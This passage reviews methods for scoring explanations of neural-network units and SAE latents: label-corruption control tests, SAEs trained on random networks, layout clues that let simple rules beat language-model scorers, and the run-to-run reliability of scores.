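The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half. The remaining labels resemble an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron, or one that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's two concepts. The extra-labels test adds false labels to random inputs until the number of labels roughly doubles. The resulting labels resemble an explanation that is too broad.

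A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests. It must also pass in simulations of units that match a concept perfectly, with concepts that appear in anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

The real units came from image and language models and included final-layer and hidden neurons of image classifiers, units that detect bird attributes such as wing colour, and the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The right concept is known for most of these units. For the hidden neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU. The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over eight sets of units.

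| Score | Labels missing | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| Top-and-random correlation | 88% | 60% | fail |
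| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | fail |

Precision fell for only 46% of units when labels were missing, because deleting labels at random doesn't change the share of the remaining labels that are correct, except by chance. Other scores fell, but often by too little to count. In the final layer of one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell for nearly every neuron when labels were added, but it fell by more than 0.001 for only 23% of them.

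Some metrics passed the tests less reliably than their averages suggest. In the final layer of a classifier for photographs of places, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of the neurons when labels were missing. Pearson correlation fell more consistently, for at least 97% of units in every set and both tests.

Errors in real explanations aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the test with real categories that were broader than the correct one, such as "animal" for "dog", or narrower. The same five scores passed. AUC and the top-and-random correlation fell more often than with random labels, but when the category was too broad, they fell for only 52% and 70% of the neurons, respectively.

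### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures occur only when a concept is rare. Suppose a unit activates at 1 on 100 of 100,000 tokens and at 0 on the rest. A perfect explanation fits exactly those 100 tokens, a narrow one fits only 50 of them, and a broad one fits all 100 plus 100 others.

| Score | Perfect | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
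| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

Half of the tokens that the broad explanation labels as active are inactive, but its AUC is almost perfect. AUC compares each active token with each inactive one, and 99,900 tokens are inactive. The 100 false labels therefore affect only about one comparison in 1,000, and each of those is a tie, which counts as half correct. If the unit were active on 10,000 tokens and the explanation added 10,000 false labels, the AUC would fall to 0.94.

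MAD has the opposite weakness. The narrow explanation leaves out 50 active tokens, which then count among the 99,950 tokens that don't fit it. Because that group is so large, its average activation rises only from 0 to 0.0005.

The correlation doesn't have this problem. For a rare concept, it is close to √(precision × recall), so the many tokens that neither activate the unit nor fit the explanation barely affect it.

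Top-and-random sampling removes this advantage. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from those that activated the unit most and 25 at random. As with the neuron for "2000" in Huang and colleagues' example, only the random inputs can reveal the false labels. With one false label per 1,000 tokens, the chance that 25 random tokens include any is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. Otherwise, the broad explanation scores the same as the perfect one. In Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations of ideal units this rare, the score fell in 2.7% of runs.

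This version of the sampling is harsher than OpenAI's. OpenAI scored whole texts, which gives 640 tokens per neuron. A selective neuron would be inactive on nearly all of them. A sample of that size would include at least one of these false labels about 47% of the time. If the unit and the false labels were ten times rarer, as they would be for many SAE latents, the chance would fall to about 6%.

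Researchers can keep the extra top inputs if they correct for the oversampling, as the later crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues does with importance sampling.

### What the tests imply for other scores

Several scores used for language models resemble scores that fail these control tests. For example, detection usually uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so its accuracy estimates balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Balanced accuracy fails the extra-labels test, which fits the earlier finding that detection hardly penalises overly broad explanations.

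PRISM's score and FADE's clarity are both based on the AUC with a and c reversed, a metric that fails the missing-labels test. A description that covers only one of a neuron's two concepts can therefore get a nearly perfect score. FADE's purity measure corresponds to a reversed AUPRC, which Oikarinen and colleagues class as borderline because it fails only when about half of all inputs contain the concept.

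Scores based on newly written texts have missing labels from the start, because researchers count the new texts as fitting the description and all ordinary texts as not fitting, even though some ordinary texts will contain the concept too. A score that ignores missing labels makes sense in this case, but it shouldn't be the only one used. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring precision on newly written sentences and recall on natural ones.

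A score can pass both tests and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known concepts to check how well each score ranks correct explanations above wrong ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pairing of unit and explanation outranks every wrong one. Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. The top-and-random correlation averaged only 0.66, and Spearman correlation 0.09.

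Cosine similarity rates a unit with a high average activation as similar to any concept that is nearly always present, a flaw that neither label test reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons in one network, cosine similarity's result on this ranking test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other score stayed the same. They recommend Pearson correlation instead.

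None of the tested units were SAE latents, and the only language-model units were output neurons. The failures should still occur with other units, because the arithmetic of rare concepts applies to any unit. The ranking results are less certain to generalize, because hidden units may not match any concept as closely as the tested units do.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) corrupted the network instead of the explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of about the same size. In another, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters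 the model. A third was the model before any training.

A noise control keeps the trained weights but gives every token a new random embedding each time it appears. The word "dog" then enters the network as a different list of numbers every time, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and was also used for the fuzzing test, in which it judges whether the right tokens in a text are marked. The score was the AUC of its answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

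The trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues show these results in graphs and also publish two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of the largest model. For each version, the table gives the average score and average token entropy of those 16 latents. Token entropy measures how many different tokens activate a latent.

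| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Fuzzing score | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

With so few latents, differences of a few hundredths are indistinguishable from chance, but the gap between the noise control and the other versions is far too large to be chance.

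The result held when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text, and when they varied the number of latents. Very small SAEs trained on the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced its activations much less accurately but had similar explanation scores.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a one-layer model and did find a difference between the trained and random networks. The two studies used different models, SAEs and scoring methods, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

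### Why random networks have interpretable latents

A random network can preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists which of many possible tokens or concepts are present, and the columns of D are their directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find a separate direction for each token or concept.

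Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks may even make their outputs sparser than their inputs, and so easier for an SAE to break down. They leave open how much of the result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random network.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. Explanations of these SAEs' latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

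This control is only partly random, because an SAE with fixed directions can still learn when to activate each latent, and the explanation score depends only on those activations. In the second version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Only the third version fixes the kind of input that activates a latent, but training can still adjust how strong that input must be.

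### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler, despite their similar scores. To measure this, they took the texts used to explain a latent and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and more tokens raise it further. (The published values are presumably rescaled, since latents in the noise control respond to many different tokens but average only about 0.55.)

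In the trained model, entropy rises from the early layers to the later ones, where latents respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random networks, it stays low in every layer. Entropy therefore distinguishes the trained model from the random networks, which the average fuzzing score doesn't do.

But entropy alone is a poor measure of abstractness. The noise control has the highest entropy in the table, although its latents respond to no concept. A latent that is active only on the word "bank", and only when it refers to money, would have an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a single meaning either, because a latent that is active on just two unrelated tokens has low entropy but is polysemantic.

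Looking at entropy and the fuzzing score together is more informative. In the random networks, latents that respond to more tokens tend to have lower scores. Only the trained network has latents that are high on both. One latent in layer 16 has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96, and seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses. The numbers differ from text to text, so the latent can't be responding to a single token.

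### Coherence without learning

One could argue that the fuzzing score is accurate for the random networks. One of their latents responds to the symbol "&" and scores 1.00, and another responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Both are monosemantic by any ordinary standard. On this view, it doesn't matter that the network is untrained, because the score is only supposed to measure whether an explanation fits a unit.

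This is a good reply if the question is whether latents are monosemantic. But the result from Heap and colleagues undermines a different inference, that a high average score means the latents represent something the network learned. An SAE could get a high average just by finding one latent per token. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

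The score can even be higher for the random network. In layers 24 and 28 of the largest model, the four published latents of the trained version average 0.71, while those of the three random versions average between 0.87 and 0.94. The later layers of the trained model have more complex latents, which are harder to explain in a sentence.

The reply also depends on high scores coming from good explanations, but some of the published examples have high scores and poor explanations. One latent in a random network has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95. Its five examples all contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "Découvrir", and none of them expresses gratitude. Another latent scores 0.92, although three of its examples contain "literature" and the other two are about Palestinian organisations and campus protests. It looks polysemantic,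 and its explanation mentions literature, meals and fog but nothing Palestinian.

The scorer may have identified the correct answers from the marks themselves, for instance because the correct marks often fell on the same letters. The AUC would make this easier to miss because it depends only on how the scorer ranks the texts. A scorer that gives every mark a low probability of being correct still gets a high AUC if it gives the correct ones a slightly higher probability than the rest. Plain accuracy would be about 0.5 for the same answers.

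## How test data and pipeline settings change the scores

The high fuzzing score of Heap and colleagues' "gratitude" latent suggests that a scorer can sometimes tell right marks from wrong ones without using the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen measures how well a simple rule that ignores the explanation can do on such tests. Other settings can also change a score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rerun the tests with different texts, explainers and wordings to see whether a latent's score stays the same.

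### Answering from the marks alone

Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen took 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 random latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the latent, with active tokens marked, and five that don't, with other tokens marked.

Chen scores the runs by balanced accuracy, so a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5 even though it is right on 20 of the 25 texts.

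The layout of the texts reveals most of the answers. Each text is a 17-token excerpt that the software cuts around the latent's strongest activation. In 91.3% of the activating texts, this activation falls on the middle token, so the correct marks nearly always include that token and the incorrect marks almost never do. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that took the same tests averaged 0.838. Chen calls such a rule explanation-free because it uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text.

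The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code, which puts the wrong marks in the same positions in every non-activating text for a given latent. If the positions were random, the wrong marks would include the middle token about a fifth of the time, and the rule would score 0.880. This is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

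The number of marks can give away the answer, wherever the marks are placed. Neuronpedia describes the wrong marks as random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as in the activating texts. In the stored runs, however, non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9. In activating texts, the software marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the text's peak activation, but it counts all active tokens when it decides how many to mark in the non-activating texts. Suppose a latent is active on four tokens in each activating text, and only two of them reach the threshold. The activating texts then get two marks each and the non-activating texts get four, so anyone could answer every question by counting. All the non-activating texts for a latent have the same number of marks, and a rule that answers no to any text with that number scores 0.969 across the 500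 latents.

Chen found similar clues in other test sets. Some newer Neuronpedia runs, on 12 latents from Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token texts in which the peak activation can fall anywhere. The middle token is therefore no longer a clue, but the number of marked tokens is. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, doesn't centre the texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating text and rarely marks that token in an activating one.

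| Test items | One-position rule | Mark-count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with delphi | 0.978 | 0.944 | not tested |

Detection has no marks, so these rules have nothing to read there.

There is little sign that the language models used the middle-token clue. For the first 50 latents, Chen looked at the items where the clue gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating texts whose middle token was marked. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to do better on latents where counting marks also worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have noticed the difference in the number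 of marks, or latents with sharp peaks may be easier both for the scorers and for counting.

A score of 0.838 alone doesn't show that the explanations are good, because a rule that uses no information about the latent scores higher. The stored scores could still reflect good explanations.

### Clues in simulation tests

The middle-token clue is just as useful for predicting activations. Suppose a latent is active only on the middle token of the 20 activating texts, always at the same strength. A prediction of 1 on the middle token of all 25 texts and 0 everywhere else would correlate with the real activations at 0.89. Real latents' activations vary in strength and often extend to neighbouring tokens, but this prediction still averaged 0.72 on 49 latents from Neuronpedia. Given the explanations, the commercial model Jev scored 0.478 on the same texts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.386.

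OpenAI's texts for GPT-2 XL aren't centred on the peak activation, so it can't be located by picking the middle token. But OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating texts before the random ones, so the order shows which texts are which. Chen predicted 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on every token of the rest. This scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of them.

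GPT-4's input didn't include the order of the texts, so it can't have used this clue, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. The result still shows how much of the score a simulator could get by recognising the top texts, with no information about which of their tokens activate the neuron.

### Splitting the correlation

The simulation score can be separated into a part for telling texts apart and a part for finding the right tokens within them. Let D be the denominator of the correlation. Then

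ρ = W ÷ D + B ÷ D

W and B are both sums over tokens. For W, each token contributes the product of two differences: its activation minus its text's average activation, and its prediction minus its text's average prediction. For B, each token contributes the product of its text's average activation minus the overall average activation, and its text's average prediction minus the overall average prediction.

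For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 on one four-token text and all zeros on another. The simulator predicts 0, 4, 4, 0 for the active text and all zeros for the inactive one, so it correctly predicts that the neuron activates on the second token of the active text but wrongly predicts that it also activates on the third.

Activations and predictions both average 2 in the active text and 1 overall. In the active text, the products of their deviations from the text's averages are 4, 12, −4 and 4. The inactive text adds nothing, so W is 16. Each of the eight tokens contributes 1 to B, so B is 8. The squared deviations from the overall averages add up to 56 for the activations and 24 for the predictions, so D is √(56 × 24), or about 36.7. The score is W/D + B/D = 0.436 + 0.218 ≈ 0.655. A third of it comes from B, which measures how well the predictions tell the two texts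 apart.

A simulator that predicts 1 throughout the active text and 0 throughout the inactive one has a W of zero but still scores 0.38, the highest score possible here for predictions that are constant within each text. In OpenAI's data, the corresponding limit averages 0.288. A simulator would reach it by predicting each text's average activation for every token in that text. GPT-4 and Jev both scored below this limit.

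On OpenAI's neurons, most of Jev's apparent improvement over GPT-4 as a simulator came from telling texts apart, not from finding the tokens that activate a neuron. Jev's average score was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. About 0.027 of this came from telling texts apart and 0.010 from the tokens within them. Jev's lead disappeared when Chen compared the rankings of activations instead of their sizes.

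### Whether the clues change the conclusions

A clue that raised every latent's score equally would inflate the scores without changing their order. To test whether the order changes, Chen built a second set of texts for the same 49 latents, using 64-token stretches of ordinary web text. Nearly every latent had five stretches containing an activation and five chosen at random. The software cut each activating stretch at a random distance from the peak. On these texts, the middle-token prediction scored 0.003. The best single position for all the latents, chosen after the fact, scored only 0.015.

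Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower. The two sets also differ in length and in the share of non-activating texts, so the clue may not explain the whole drop.

The order of the latents changed much less. Their scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.732, while their scores on Neuronpedia's texts had a correlation of 0.512 with the middle-token prediction. Before running the comparison, Chen had decided to call the clue harmful to rankings only if the second correlation was clearly larger, but it was smaller.

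This result is reassuring, but it covers only one scorer and 49 latents from one SAE. When Chen ran the same test on invented scores, it flagged a distortion only when the clue made up at least 60% of the mixture, so it could have missed a smaller distortion in the real scores.

The new texts also provide good evidence that a model can use an explanation. Shuffling the explanations between latents lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 0.194 to 0.019. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, came from finding the right tokens within a text.

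Layout clues are a bigger problem when a model is trained on texts that contain them. Chen trained a small network to predict active tokens from an explanation and one of Neuronpedia's texts. It scored 0.526 on new latents, while the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new web texts, the network trained with explanations scored only 0.193. Much of what it had learned was evidently how Neuronpedia cuts its texts, although it could also have learned which words tend to activate latents in general.

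### Measuring whether a score repeats

A score without clues may still be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance between latents comes from lasting differences in how well they score, while the variance within latents comes from changes in the same latent's score from one run to the next. The two variances are equal at an ICC of 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

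For example, suppose three latents score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If a repeat of the test gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the estimated ICC is 0.96. If it gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the estimate is −0.65. The average score is 0.5 every time, so comparing averages would not show how much the individual scores changed.

A true share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate can be when the runs disagree a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their negative values as consistency below chance, but the usual interpretation is that the true ICC is close to zero. *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip*, a biology study that uses the same statistic, gives this interpretation.

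Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAE latents from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with about 250 active latents in a typical experiment. Gemini Flash scored all the explanations, and also wrote them except where the explainer was the thing being varied. They changed one setting at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
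- For the random draw, they picked ten texts from the 100 that activate the latent most, and repeated this five times.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- For the wording, they compared each explanation with three paraphrases of it.

They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. The table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
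|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when an explanation is reworded, which is desirable. Detection scores also stay stable when the explainer changes, and van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable of the four scores overall. But no score is reliable across random draws, where detection has a lower ICC than fuzzing in both models.

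Fuzzing did badly on everything, including paraphrases, but this may be specific to the setup. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When a test is this close to guessing, the latents' scores differ mostly by chance, so the ICC will be low however carefully one repeats the test. Paulo and colleagues' SAE latents scored much higher on fuzzing, so real differences between latents could affect the scores more in their version of the test.

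### Why simulation scores changed between draws

In all five draws, one Pythia latent got nearly the same explanation, which was about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanation can't have caused such large changes in the simulation score, so the texts used for scoring probably did. Researchers therefore can't check reliability just by comparing explanations from different runs.

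Part of the problem seems to affect whole draws rather than individual latents. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If the software had picked texts independently for each latent, averages over so many latents would have differed by only a few hundredths, and there would be no reason to see the same pattern in two unrelated models. Purity shows a similar pattern. Perhaps each draw took texts from the same places in the ranking for every latent, and some of those choices made the test much harder.

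For the draws, Van der Ben and colleagues used a version of the ICC that assumes no run scores systematically higher or lower than another. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) call this version "invalid and misleading" when such shifts are present, and recommend also reporting a version that ignores the shifts. A uniform shift would not change the order of the latents, so the near-zero ICC values may exaggerate how much individual latents changed rank.

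But the ranking of the latents did change between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how much the ten best latents from each draw overlapped, relative to two random lists. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and identical lists would score about 50. For simulation, the value was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, which a shift of the whole draw can't explain. When only the wording changed, the values were 28 and 44. Using simulation scores from one draw to choose ten latents for closer study is therefore about as good as choosing them at random.

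The result may not apply fully to OpenAI's version of simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the score as a correlation over tokens, but the prompt they print is for one number per text. If they used that prompt, each score is computed from very few numbers. With ten or twenty texts, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2 or 0.3 by chance, which would produce much of the instability they found. OpenAI's version uses 640 tokens per neuron, but they come from only ten texts, so its scores can also depend on which texts are sampled.

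### Differences between corpora

A low ICC across draws is a fault in the measurement, because the latent hasn't changed. A change in score between corpora may reflect a real difference in what activates the latent. For example, a latent that detects comments in computer code will rarely activate strongly on Wikipedia, and the text that weakly activates it there may have no clear theme.

Some of the examples resemble those in the study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, because each corpus on its own would have suggested a single concept. One Pythia latent was explained as bacterial species on the Pile, diseases and infections on Wikipedia, and computer viruses on code, with simulation scores from 0.69 to 0.88. It may respond to a broad concept of infection, or to two concepts that share a word. An Apertus latent was explained as titles on the Pile, the passive voice on Wikipedia, and assembly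 language on code, with scores from 0.48 to 0.81.

Specialised latents can't explain all of the inconsistency, because Van der Ben and colleagues also found inconsistent scores between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text. They attribute this to chance differences in the texts each corpus supplies. The choice of corpus also affects which latents get a score. Of the Pythia latents, 258 had at least one activating text in the Pile sample, but only 215 did in the Wikipedia sample.

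### Comparing types of SAE

Researchers often use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another, so Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. For simulation, the random draw accounted for about half of the variation in both models and the corpus for nearly 40%, while the type of SAE accounted for only 2% or 3%. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus, where its share was 15% according to an appendix and 11% according to the main text. The four pipeline settings together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did for every score and both models.

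These shares probably understate the differences between SAEs. On Pythia, the three SAE types had average simulation scores of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76. The averages for the four corpora varied slightly less, from 0.57 to 0.71, yet the corpus has a far larger share. This is probably because the same latent can be scored on several corpora, so changes in individual latents' scores count towards the corpus's share. Different SAEs have different latents, so only their averages can be compared.

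The averages still suggest that the choice of corpus alone could produce a gap in scores as large as the one between two types of SAE. This matters if one paper tests its SAE on the Pile and another tests a different SAE on code. A single study that uses the same corpus, explainer and texts for both SAEs avoids much of this problem. It would still need to repeat the comparison on several samples of text, because a difference between the SAEs might appear in one sample and not in another.

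### What to report with a score

Chen recommends publishing every explanation score alongside the score that the best rule that uses no explanation gets on the same items. An explanation score counts as evidence about the explanations only if it beats that rule's score and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting the part of the correlation that comes from within texts.

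Better test items would remove some clues in advance. Cutting texts at random distances from the peak removes the middle-token clue. For fuzzing, the software could copy the pattern of marks from a random activating text onto each non-activating one. Chen proves that a rule using only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, but hasn't built such a test. Even then, a scorer might identify the correctly marked texts because their marks all fall on similar words, as may have happened with the "gratitude" latent. Testing with shuffled explanations would reveal this, because the scorer would still do well with the wrong explanation.

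Recomputing activations on short texts also requires putting GPT-2's beginning-of-text marker in front of each text. GPT-2's internal numbers are extremely large at the first position, which the first real word occupies if the marker is missing. In Chen's check, the median correlation between recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's published values was 0.98 with the marker and only 0.08 without it.

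Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that report explanation scores:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- how many activating texts were used, and how they were selected
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

For the last item, they suggest repeating the test with several random draws, since this setting takes the least work to vary. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of top latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Passing both thresholds shows that a score is repeatable, but the score may still not measure the explanation. For example, scores that depended on how sharply each latent peaks in a cropped text might also repeat very well.

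The checklist leaves out the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, reports that replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge gave scores that correlated with the original ones at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE. The choice between these two related models therefore had little effect on which latents scored well. But correlation doesn't measure changes in the overall level of the scores, and that level fell sharply when Choi and colleagues switched simulators. Papers should name the scorer as well as the explainer.
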